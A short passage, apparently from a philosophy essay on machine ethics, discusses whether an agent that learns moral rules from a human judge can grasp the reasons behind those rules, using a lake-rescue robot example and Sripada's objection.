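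But the judge alone decides what counts as a reason. If the judge had said that the robot should wait because someone on the shore had brown hair, the agent would have learned that rule just as readily. On a lake where people swim for pleasure, an agent with the rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them" would keep pulling out swimmers who didn't need help until the judge objected. The agent follows rules that represent reasons, but it depends on the judge to notice when they no longer do.

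Unlike the cheese agent, an agent that learns from a judge can change its moral aims without a change in its reward function. But its acceptance of whatever the judge says is still fixed, so Sripada could reply as he did to a higher-order reward function. The judge could teach the agent to rescue dogs, but the agent could not work out from its rule about people that a drowning dog needs help too.
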